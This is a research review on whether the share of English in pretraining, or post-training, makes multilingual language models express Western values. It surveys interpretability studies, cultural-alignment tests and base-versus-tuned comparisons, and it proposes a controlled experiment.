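Translating a question about values into another language usually changes a model's answer, but the new answer is often still closer to American or Dutch opinion than to the opinion of that language's speakers. Two accounts of how a model stores what it learns each explain half of this pattern.

In the first account, a model's knowledge is tied to the language of the text it came from. What the model learned from Arabic pages is available mainly when the query is in Arabic, so it draws on Arabic text to answer an Arabic question about divorce. In the second, the model converts text in any language into a shared internal form, processes it mostly in that form, and converts the result back into the language of the query. If English pages shaped the shared form most, the model would default to the values it learned from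 them in every language.

| | Language-bound storage | Shared space shaped by English |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that appears only on Arabic pages | The model recalls it in Arabic but not in English | The model recalls it in both |
| A question about divorce in Arabic | The answer resembles Arabic text | The answer resembles English text, written in Arabic |
| More English pages in the training mixture | Arabic answers hardly change | Arabic answers change along with English ones |

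Both accounts could be partly true. A shared space could also blend all the training languages without leaning toward English, so evidence of a shared space does not show that its values are Western.

### Facts that depend on the language of the question

Facts are easier to test than values because factual questions have correct answers. *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) tested mBERT, the 2018 model trained on Wikipedia, with fill-in-the-blank statements in 53 languages, such as "Paris is the capital of ___". For each blank, mBERT ranked candidates of the right type, such as cities.

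On the same facts, mBERT was less than 60% as accurate in 32 languages as it was in English. Its answers also leaned toward the home country of the language. For statements about where something was created, its most frequent answer was Germany in German, Italy in Italian and the Netherlands in Dutch, although it was Japan in English. Choosing the most common answer across languages raised accuracy from 35.0% (English alone) to 41.1%, which suggests that the facts mBERT could recall differed partly between languages. *X-FACTR* (2020), a similar test in 23 languages, found that multilingual models recalled almost half of the facts in only one language.

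These results favor language-bound storage, but they come from small, early models. The home-country answers may also be guesses. A model that has not learned where something was made may answer "Italia" because it is a likely word in an Italian sentence. Models may guess in the same way on value questions, because there is no correct answer to recall.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) found more sharing between languages in larger models. The researchers used causal tracing, which means disrupting a model's internal activity until it can no longer answer, then restoring one part at a time to see which part brings the answer back. For questions about capital cities, the important parts were in similar layers of the network whatever the language. When the researchers blended the internal activity for an English question with that for its translation,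 the model's accuracy generally stayed between its accuracies in the two languages. But the names of capital cities are among the most frequently repeated facts on the web, and a fact that appears on only a few Arabic pages may be harder to recall in English.

### Reading the middle layers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the token's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and the model normally converts only the final state into probabilities for the next token. A method called the logit lens applies that conversion after each layer to give a rough reading of the model's prediction at that point.

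Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training corpus was 89.7% English. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word. For example, a prompt might give four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" (flower) without one. In the 80-layer version of the model, the readings went through three phases:

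1. In layers 1 to 40, no word or language stood out.
2. In layers 41 to 70, the English word, such as "flower", was the most likely, although the prompt asked for Chinese.
3. In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because English dominated the training text. They do not conclude that the model translates into English and back. Most of the internal state in those layers had little bearing on the next word, so the logit lens could not read it.

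Schut and colleagues extended the test to whole sentences in four models. English equivalents often appeared in the middle layers before the model produced a noun or verb in another language. They appeared much less often for grammatical words in Llama 3.1 and Aya. The table shows how often they appeared when the models wrote in Mandarin.

| Model | Training languages listed in the study | Mandarin words with an English equivalent in the internal states |
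|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

The order fits the idea that a more multilingual mixture makes a model less centered on English, but the four models also differ in design and size. Size alone can't explain the order, since Aya has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1.

Schut and colleagues conclude that models make key decisions in a space close to English, a stronger claim than Wendler and colleagues make. Their best evidence comes from adding a pattern for a topic, such as animals, to the model's internal state while it wrote. The model wrote about the topic more reliably when the pattern came from English sentences than from sentences in the output language. This suggests that English-like states affect what the model writes, which the logit lens can't show.

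*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) also calls the method suggestive rather than causal. In its readings, Qwen-3 shifted toward English in earlier layers than two models adapted for Japanese did. *OpenSeal* (2026) found an English-dominated middle phase throughout the training of two 7-billion-parameter models given Chinese prompts. The English readings were generally weaker in the model trained on multilingual text than in the one trained only on parallel text (passages paired with their translations).

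### Tracing shared features

Circuit tracing gives a more detailed view than the logit lens. Researchers train a second network to describe a model's internal activity in terms of features. These are patterns that are usually inactive and tend to respond to one recognizable thing, such as smallness or French text. The researchers then estimate how strongly each feature promotes or suppresses later ones, and use these estimates to draw a graph from the prompt to the answer. To check the graph, they change some features and see whether the answer changes as expected.

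Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

The interventions are stronger evidence that languages share features. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" also worked in each language, and replacing the features that track the language changed only the language of the answer. The synonym swap worked only with features at about four times their normal strength, so the graph is at best a simplified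 picture of the model.

Anthropic's researchers also compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. They report that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. However, the shared features for "large" had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages. The researchers describe the model's representation as multilingual, with English as the default output.

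In a preliminary follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) noticed that the feature overlap between translations grew with the length of the text. The overlap was also higher for the last sentences of translated paragraphs than for the first, while unrelated sentences showed the reverse. This fits a model that builds up a fuller shared representation as it processes the text, and is harder to explain as an artifact of features that activate for unrelated reasons.

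Grammar seems to be shared too. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that removing only the multilingual features from two models made it almost impossible to detect properties such as number and tense from their internal states, in any of the languages.

### Does the shared space need English?

Most of the models compared so far differ in much more than their language mixtures. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models. The main ones had 178 million parameters and were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text, with English making up between 20% and 90% of it. Another model was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

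A shared middle region formed in all of these models, including the one without English. As the share of English in the mixture rose, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones grew from 77% to 84%. So a model may develop a shared space whatever its mixture, while the mixture influences which language the space resembles most. This is better evidence about cause than a comparison of finished models, but the researchers used very small models and did not test their values.

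In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used larger models to examine when English appears. They looked for passages that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then used activation patching, which here meant copying the internal state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time.

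In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, copying the state from layer 15 or 16 tended to switch the output to English. A state from a completely different passage worked just as well, so the state carried a language signal but no detectable content. Content appeared at layer 17. On a four-option reading test, copying the state from the matching question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying a state from another question gave about 26%. The choice between languages other than English came later, around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

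This complicates the claim that models "think in English". Some of the English visible in middle layers may be a default choice of output language, separate from the meaning of the text. However, the copied states that triggered the switch came from prompts asking for English, so the experiment is better evidence of where an English signal is located than of English being the default. The researchers also changed only the last position in the prompt, so information about the content could be present earlier at other positions. All three models were only pretrained, so this order doesn't depend on post-training.

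Some models also use English explicitly. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and found that they often translated a task into English and planned in English before answering. After controlling for length, removing the translation tool made the agents' behavior less consistent across languages, especially in the models that had relied on it most. The agents followed instructions to reason in the task's language less than 1% of the time. If a model handled a value question this way, translation could introduce an English-language default into the answer, but the experiment did not measure values.

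### When the output language slips

Xue and colleagues found that mT5, after fine-tuning only on English, sometimes gave the right answer in the wrong language, an error they call "accidental translation." It translated whole phrases and sometimes switched languages partway through a word. In one Russian answer, it wrote the first half of "chloroplast" in English and the second half in Russian. It did this without ever having trained on paired translations.

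Xue and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on English answers lowered the probability of words in other languages until English became the most likely answer to any question. When they mixed multilingual text back in, at one part in a hundred, they lowered the sampling exponent α from 0.3 to 0.1. This brought the languages' shares closer to equal, with English getting about three times Yoruba's share, compared with 28 times in pretraining. Adding the multilingual text cut answers that did not occur in the passage by more than 70% in the two smallest versions of the model, but some of those answers differed from the passage only in grammar or character encoding, so the figure does not measure translation alone.

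So little text is unlikely to have retaught mT5 its languages. The model had probably kept its ability in them, and the fine-tuning had changed which language it tended to write in. This fits the idea that content and output language are partly separate inside the model. It also means a model can return to writing Russian without changing the content of its answer.

### What a second language does to English

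*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether adding a second language to the training text changes a model's English, which should not happen if storage is strictly bound to language. It used 40 models of 310 million parameters, all with the same design, tokenizer and training procedure. Some learned only English, and the others learned English and one of eight languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

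Two separately trained models use different internal coordinates, so their states can't be compared directly. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore rotated one model's coordinates to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then located 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as individualism against collectivism or sacred against secular, and averaged how far apart the two models placed each concept. Since even two English-only models differ by chance, they subtracted that ordinary difference:

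extra difference = difference(English-only, bilingual) − average difference(English-only, English-only)

A bilingual model can't match an English-only model in both the amount of English and the total amount of training. The researchers matched one of these amounts at a time, training the two models on either the same English documents or different ones.

| What the two models had in common | English documents | Median extra difference | Ordinary difference between English-only models |
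|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 0.16 | 2.26 |
| Amount of English | Separate | 0.18 | 2.26 |
| Total training | Same | 0.53 | 3.20 |
| Total training | Separate | 0.32 | 3.20 |

The extra difference was positive in all four comparisons and, on average, largest in the middle layers. The same English concept could move toward opposite ends of a contrast depending on which second language the model learned. These results are evidence against strictly separate storage for each language, because learning another language seems to change how a model represents English.

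But the effect is small. With the amount of English matched, adding a second language produced a difference only 7 to 8% larger than a new random start does. That increase is about one standard deviation of the differences among English-only models. The baseline for each training length comes from only three pairs of English-only models, and each bilingual condition had only one random start. The eight languages therefore provide less independent confirmation than they seem to.

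The result's implications for values are even less clear. As a control, Mukherjee and colleagues tested 100 words for ordinary physical things, including body parts. These moved slightly more than the cultural concepts, with an average extra difference of 0.48 compared with 0.39. A second language therefore appears to change English representations in general, with no special effect on cultural concepts. The study also did not test whether the concepts moved toward the views of the second language's speakers, or whether the models' answers changed.

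### Looking for cultural values

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) looks for culture inside models by measuring how much naming a country changes their internal state just before they answer. The researchers wrote 9,261 scenarios about social norms in 75 countries, such as whether a host should open a gift at once, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B with and without the country's name.

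Naming the United States changed the model's internal state least in all three models, and naming other English-speaking countries also changed it less than naming most countries did. In effect, a prompt that named no country put the model in nearly the same state as one about an American scenario. The answers showed the same default. When the prompt named no country, the share of answers that fitted local norms was 22 to 26 percentage points higher for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

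The models' internal states also tended to be similar for countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey, with correlations of 0.34, 0.28 and 0.52 for the three models across 43 countries. These correlations are modest, and they could come from knowledge about the countries rather than from any values the models express by default.

In a further experiment, prompts stated a false norm for a country, and the models usually followed it. Preventing the answer and the later parts of the prompt from drawing on that statement raised the share of answers that fitted the real norm from 18% to 58% in Llama and from 14% to 67% in Gemma. These shares were about as high as when the prompt did not include the false norm, so the models still had the knowledge but had not used it. In the same way, a model might know what most Egyptians think about divorce and still give its default answer to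 a question in Arabic.

Other work looks for smaller components. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) identified neurons, the individual units of the network, that matter for culture in general and others that matter for particular cultures, partly by switching neurons off and measuring how much accuracy fell on four cultural tests. Two of the tests measure cultural knowledge, one measures knowledge and values together, and one measures understanding of cultural values. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tried to separate the neurons for a culture from those for its language. This distinction matters most here because, if the two are separate, asking in Arabic need not activate what a model has learned about Egyptian opinion.

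In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) changed the internal states of three models to move their choices along one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map of cultural values. The choices also shifted along the other axis. The two axes are linked in a similar way in human survey data, so the models may have learned which values tend to go together.

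Arif and colleagues varied the country in the prompt, not the language of the query. Wendler, Schut and the Anthropic researchers varied the language, but they tested words and facts rather than values. None of them traced how a model arrives at its answer to the same value question in two languages. Until someone does, the persistence of Western answers in Arabic or Hindi is consistent with both an English-shaped shared space and post-training that rewards the same answers in every language.

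## Does the language mixture cause the Western skew?

The causal claim is that, of two models with the same design, size, tokenizer and post-training, the one pretrained on a larger share of English will express default values closer to those of people in rich Western countries. If post-training produces a model's Western answers, changing the language mixture won't remove them.

A weaker version of the claim is that English data shifts the values of the base model (the model after pretraining alone), but post-training then overwrites the shift. Users of the finished model would never notice such an effect.

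### Rival explanations

Several other factors could produce the same skew or hide a real effect of English.

| Factor | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Post-training by American companies | Raters, written principles and example answers reward certain positions, whatever the pretraining mixture |
| Content of the text | The people who write online may be richer and more secular than their neighbors in every language |
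| English by non-Western writers | A larger share of English need not mean a larger share of Western opinion |
| Translated text | Pages in Arabic or Hindi may carry opinions first written in English |
| Survey artifacts | The choice of questions, or the way a model handles them, may create or exaggerate the skew |

English text is less Western than people often assume. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets by whether they had cultural content and which place they described. One dataset was CulturaX, a web corpus built partly from mC4. Among its English documents with cultural content and an identifiable place, 18% were about the United States, 8% were about India, and the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada each accounted for 3% to 5%. German text was far more concentrated, with 63% about Germany.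 These figures are based on a page's subject, not its writer, so an American's travel blog about Delhi counts as Indian.

Sahu and colleagues point out that extending a dataset to new languages by translation alone doesn't increase its cultural diversity. A mixture could be half non-English by token count and still consist largely of content that English speakers wrote.

Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the skew reflects the survey (ten English questions reduced to two coordinates) more than the training data. They found that the Arabic-adapted AceGPT-7B did not move toward Arab values on the Inglehart-Welzel map, even on a generous reading of its incomplete answers. Three Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba trained heavily on Chinese text, also landed well inside the map's self-expression half. But Durmus and colleagues found a similar skew with 2,556 questions and a different measure, so the ten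 questions can't be the whole explanation.

### Models with more Arabic

The most cited evidence that the language mixture causes the skew comes from *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024). The researchers gave four models the region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status of real survey respondents, and had the models answer 30 WVS questions as each person. They used 303 descriptions from Egypt and 303 from the United States, matched on everything except region. When two matched people had given the same answer to a question, the researchers left it out because it could not reveal a difference between the countries.

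The table shows the percentage scores, averaged over English and Arabic prompts. The partial-credit score also rewards near misses on ordered scales.

| Model | Training text | Egypt, partial credit | US, partial credit | Egypt, exact match | US, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mostly English | 48.6 | 64.9 | 26.0 | 39.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Mostly English | 46.3 | 63.1 | 24.5 | 36.7 |
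| mT0-XXL | More evenly multilingual | 45.9 | 55.5 | 27.9 | 31.4 |
| AceGPT | Llama 2 Chat, trained further on Arabic and English | 47.8 | 52.8 | 29.7 | 27.7 |

With partial credit, all four models matched Americans better than Egyptians, but the gap was 16 to 17 points for the two mostly English models and 5 to 10 points for the others. On exact matches, AceGPT was slightly closer to Egyptians than to Americans, although the paper describes all four models as closer to Americans.

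The most useful comparison is between Llama 2 Chat and AceGPT, which is Llama 2 with further training. The extra training raised the partial-credit score for Egypt by 1.5 points and lowered the score for the United States by 10.3. So the gap narrowed mainly because the model became worse at imitating Americans, which AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute to forgetting. The gap would also have narrowed if the model's answers had merely become more erratic. But exact matches for Egypt rose by 5 points, which suggests that AceGPT did learn something about Egyptians.

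mT0-XXL is harder to interpret. It matched Egyptians no better than Llama 2 Chat did with partial credit, and it matched Americans better when prompted in Arabic than in English. It also differs from Llama in design and post-training, so its mixture is only one possible reason for its smaller gap.

Because every prompt described a person, the study measures how well models imitate Egyptians and Americans, not what the models say by default. AlKhamissi and colleagues predicted that an Arabic-only model would match Egyptians better than an English-only model of the same size, but they could not test this because the Arabic models then available couldn't follow the instructions.

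### Languages with more text online

Kazemi and colleagues compared languages within a single model. They put 94 WVS questions to GPT-4o for 21 country-language pairs, asking in the language and telling the model to answer as a citizen of the country. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the population's average by at least half of that average. The logarithm of a language's share of the world's websites accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates (a correlation of about −0.66). The error rate was more than five times as high for the lowest-resource languages as for the highest-resource ones. For the older GPT-4-turbo, the share of websites accounted for 72% of the variation.

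These relationships are strong, but GPT-4o has only one language mixture, so the study can't show how any country's score would have changed if OpenAI had used less English. It can suggest that a model represents a society better when more text exists in that society's language. However, the number of websites also correlates with national wealth, which strongly predicted a country's resemblance to GPT in Atari and colleagues' data.

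Another problem is that the error rule counts smaller deviations as errors when a population averages near the low end of a scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model's answer of 3 is an error if the population averages 2, but if the population averages 8, the answer has to fall to 4 before it counts. Kazemi and colleagues also excluded Mandarin, which was high-resource by their definition and had an unusually high error rate. Including it would probably have weakened the relationship.

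From GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o, error rates in low-resource languages fell by about 10 percentage points relative to those in high-resource languages, while errors for the United States rose. The distribution of languages on the web can't have changed much in that time, so OpenAI must have changed something else, whether the data it selected, the tokenizer or the post-training.

### Tracing answers to documents

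Better evidence that pretraining text affects cultural output comes from a model whose corpus is public. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied OLMo-7B and its corpus, Dolma. They had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, she probably likes to eat", 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing. Their method, MEMOED, then checks whether the model could have learned each pairing of a culture and an item from the corpus:

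1. Find the documents that mention both, for example Japan and miso soup, close enough together for the model to have seen them at once.
2. Keep a document if it mentions that culture at least as often as all others combined. If the two terms are within two sentences of each other, half as often is enough.
3. Divide the number of documents kept by the number that mention the item at all.
4. Compare this score across all the cultures for which the model produced the item. The pairing counts as memorized if a culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

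By this test, 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing items were memorized associations. Cultures mentioned frequently in Dolma had more memorized associations, and some rarely mentioned cultures had none. Items tied to frequently mentioned cultures also appeared more often in answers about other cultures. For example, OLMo described a Korean neighbor as wearing a kimono.

If values work in the same way, a model would fill gaps in its knowledge of Egyptian opinion with the opinions it has read most often. But MEMOED counts how often a corpus mentions a culture, and Dolma is almost entirely in English, so the result supports an effect of content more than one of language. If content drives the effect, an English corpus with more pages about Egypt should also produce better answers about Egypt. Moreover, Li and colleagues tested food and clothing, which are matters of knowledge rather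 than values.

### Better at a language, no closer to its speakers

If a lack of text in a language kept a model from expressing local values, the model might move closer to the values of the language's speakers as it got better at the language. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural* with three sizes of Google's Gemma and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. They asked each model, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write their replies. The prompts named no country. They used GPT-3.5 to sort the replies into those for and against, then correlated the share in favor on each topic with the share in the WVS and the European Values Study.

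In the Gemma family, models that scored higher on language benchmarks also tended to match local opinion better in all four languages. In the OpenAI family, this was true only in English. The relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance in Danish and Portuguese, and it was negative in Dutch. The published version adds a third family, OLMo, for which Rystrøm and colleagues again found no consistent pattern.

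The lean toward the United States also varied by language. When prompted in Dutch, five of the six Gemma and OpenAI models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion. Three did the equivalent in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. Rystrøm and colleagues chose Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country. They reasoned that Danish prompts should bring out Danish values if pretraining text determines values, and American ones if English-based post-training does. But a mostly English pretraining mixture could also give a model American values in Danish if the model stores what it learns in a space shared across languages, so American answers wouldn't rule out pretraining as the cause.

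The study is also weak evidence against the mixture as the cause for other reasons. A model's ability in Danish is a poor guide to its share of Danish training text, because ability transfers from English. The populations compared hold similar opinions, with most correlations between countries between 0.7 and 0.95, so there was little difference for the models to reproduce. How consistently a model answered repeated questions also predicted its match with local opinion better than its language ability did.

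### What more languages add to the text

Adding languages could change a model's values only by changing the content of its training data. Sahu and colleagues added languages to several datasets one at a time, from the largest language to the smallest. The proportion of items with cultural content soon stopped rising, while the number of places those items described kept growing. A wider mixture thus exposes a model to more societies without making its training data more cultural overall.

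The finding about places is more reliable than the finding about culture. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the automatic labels for English agreed with the majority of human annotators at 0.94 for place and 0.27 for culture. "Cultural content" also includes holidays, dishes and personal names, and a page can take a firm position on divorce without mentioning any of these.

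Sahu and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens after pretraining. About 65% of the CulturaX sample had cultural content, compared with 12% of Dolci (example instructions), 18% of UltraFeedback (preference data), and under 1% of OpenThoughts (reasoning training data). They describe this as a decline at every stage, although the share is higher in the preference data than in the instructions. For the later stages they labeled only the users' prompts, assuming that a cultural prompt would get a cultural answer. A prompt that asks for general advice would count as having no cultural content even if the answer took a position that most Jordanians reject.

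### What post-training changes

Post-training is the strongest rival explanation, because researchers can observe its effects by testing the same model before and after. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) made this comparison for nine models built on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. It used 245 of Durmus and colleagues' questions that pollsters had asked in all seven countries being compared. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more similar Llama 2's answers were to Americans' answers than to those of people in three other countries.

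| Compared with | Base model | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Every model tested agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before post-training, and more with Americans afterward. Agreement with Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, did not change significantly. Meta trained the base version of Llama 2 on text that was nearly 90% English, yet by this measure the model had almost no American lean.

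That is strong evidence against the mixture as the cause, but post-training may have brought out a Western skew that the base model already had. Pretraining doesn't teach a model to answer multiple-choice questions. If a base model spreads its probability over all the options, it will resemble every country about equally, whatever it has absorbed about divorce or religion.

A second experiment by Ryan and colleagues supports pretraining as the source of the skew. They examined the reward model used to train the chatbot Starling. A reward model scores possible answers during preference tuning, and the chatbot learns to prefer those with high scores. The researchers collected 554 Reddit questions that ask for a country, such as which has the best flag, and used the reward model to score 181 countries as answers. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' views of countries in a 2017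 Gallup poll. Starling did not adopt this ranking. Its preferences stayed close to those of its base model, Mistral, and the models built on Llama 2 also resembled one another. On subjects that preference tuning doesn't cover, a model seems to keep what it learned in pretraining.

Ryan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can favor American English over other kinds. They tested models on a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. Before post-training, the models guessed about equally well from transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian players. Fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy by 29 percentage points for American players, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. This is a difference in ability rather than values, but it shows a model shifting toward American English without any change to its pretraining mixture.

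### Same pretraining, different values

Ryan and colleagues tested models that other teams had released, so they couldn't isolate any one step. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, did the post-training themselves. They fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, each on either the English part of WildChat (real conversations with GPT-3.5) or Alpaca (model-written instructions and answers), both of which are public. At intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply supported the position in question, opposed it or stayed neutral.

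Training quickly shifted the models' replies toward the stances in their training examples. On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral replies by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of the run. Training the same model on Alpaca left the share of neutral replies almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. These shifts match the stances in the datasets, since 72% of the sampled WildChat items were neutral and 67% of the sampled Alpaca items were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach values.

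Bhatia and colleagues report that preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same stance and differed in style. But on climate change, two of the three tuning methods raised support by 20 and 27 points. When the researchers wrote new pairs of answers with opposite stances, direct preference optimization changed the models' stances considerably, while another method hardly changed them.

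This experiment shows that post-training can change a model's expressed values while the pretraining mixture stays the same. Bhatia and colleagues measured stances on topics but did not compare them with any country's opinions, so the experiment does not show that post-training causes the Western skew. They leave separating the effects of pretraining from those of post-training to later work.

Other comparisons of base and post-trained models also show that post-training matters, but the direction of its effect varies. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), which tested whether models put social norms or personal preferences first, instruction tuning moved Llama clearly and Qwen slightly toward personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward norms. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that instruction tuning turned the value profiles of two Llama 3.2 models by more than 80 degrees, but those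 of Llama 2 and Llama 3 by less than 7. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that post-training erases differences between cultures when models stand in for survey respondents.

The effects of post-training also depend partly on pretraining. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), base models already represented five kinds of moral concern separately, and post-training strengthened or compressed these representations without adding new ones. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models and found that their values differed by base model. The difference persisted when the team trained its own reward models and varied the source and amount of preference data. Reward models trained on the same preference data can therefore still favor different values if their base models differ.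 But base models differ in far more than their languages, so the study can't show whether the language mixture is responsible.

### Models from different countries

Chinese developers presumably train on more Chinese text than American ones do, so similar values in their models would be evidence against the mixture as the cause of the skew. Several studies, including the ten-model study in 11 languages, found such similarity. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) instead found that models reflect the values of their creators' societies. It argues that instruction tuning is the more likely source, because the web is too large and diverse for developers to have manipulated pretraining data substantially. But the routine choice of how much Chinese and English text to sample could have the same effect as manipulation.

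Similar values in models from different countries don't rule out the language mixture as a cause either. Few Chinese developers have published their mixtures, and the English share may still be large. The models could also have similar values because they learned from the same model's outputs, which would let an American company's post-training influence models it had no part in developing. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, Qwen, a Chinese model, also became more neutral on immigration after training on GPT-3.5's conversations. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues examined had learned from GPT-4's judgments of which answer was better.

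English post-training can also change the values a model expresses in other languages. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic text that expressed compassion for animals, then post-trained it on either general helpfulness data or programming data, all in English. The programming version kept far more of the compassion, scoring 32 percentage points higher than the helpfulness version on English questions about animals and 26 points higher on questions in other languages. If English post-training has a similar effect on values about divorce or religion, it could explain why a model gives Western answers in Hindi, even if the pretraining mixture contributed nothing.

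### The same text in different languages

To separate the effect of a language from the effect of what people write in it, researchers need the same text in several languages. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) trained mT5 further on translations of the same passages into Persian, Korean, Hindi and Russian. The passages came from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran. They used the same gap-filling task as pretraining, so the experiment resembles a short extension of pretraining more than the post-training of a chatbot. They tested the model before and after this training with 237 of Arora and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank statements in 13 languages.

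Between 9% and 43% of the answers changed after training on the religious texts, and between 7% and 35% after training on Wikipedia or English news articles. On average, only 14% of the changes occurred with just one of the four training languages. The rest also occurred after training on the same text in another language. In this experiment, the language of the text had little effect on which answers changed, but more on the overall direction of change. Training on Persian text in particular often moved the model in a different direction from the other three languages.

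The content of the training text did not explain the changes well either. Reuters news, which the researchers had included as a neutral source, tended to change more answers than articles from the New Yorker or Fox News. Choenni and colleagues also estimated which training sentences had contributed most to each change. When training in two languages had produced the same change, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. Many of the changes may have occurred because a small model's preference between two words flips easily. Most of the analysis used a 300-million-parameter version of mT5, trained on at most 10,000 more sentences, a tiny amount compared with a trillion tokens of pretraining. The model's answers still matched human opinion poorly afterward.

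### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would vary the mixture, hold everything else constant and measure values at both stages:

1. Pretrain models with the same design, tokenizer and number of tokens, but with English making up, say, 10%, 50% or 90% of the text. Keep the other languages in the same proportions to one another, and train several models at each share from different random starts.
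2. Ask the base models value questions in several languages, using text completion as well as multiple choice, and compare the answers with those of many countries.
3. Give every model exactly the same post-training.
4. Ask the questions again.

If the total amount of training text is fixed, adding English also reduces the amount of Arabic and Hindi. The test would therefore need a second series of models, like Foroutan and colleagues', in which English is added to a constant amount of text in other languages.

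| Before post-training | After identical post-training | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| More English, more Western | More English, more Western | The mixture contributes to the skew that users see |
| More English, more Western | No difference between models | The mixture affects base models, but post-training overwrites the effect |
| No difference | All equally Western | Post-training or the shared content of the text causes the skew |
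| No difference | More English, more Western | Post-training brings out something the base models had learned but did not show |

Two further sets of models could separate the effect of language from that of content. In one, the researchers would replace the Arabic web pages with Arabic translations of American pages. If the model were as Western as one trained on the English originals, the language would not matter. In the other, they would keep the English share constant but take the English text from Nigerian and Indian sites instead of American and British ones.

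As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied the language mixture in pretraining and measured the effect on a model's cultural values. Foroutan and colleagues varied the English share but tested only the models' ability. Harrasse and colleagues also varied it but examined only the models' internal features. Bhatia and colleagues tracked values but varied only the post-training.

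Foroutan and colleagues have already trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of this kind, and post-training and surveying such models would take much less computation, so cost is probably not the main obstacle. A bigger problem may be that small models answer surveys too inconsistently. Ryan and colleagues found shifts of only 2 to 6 percentage points, and the models that Moore and colleagues found to be about as consistent as people had at least 34 billion parameters. An experiment with 3-billion-parameter models could detect a large effect of English, but noise could hide a modest one.

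## What changes the values a multilingual model expresses, and which changes are wanted?

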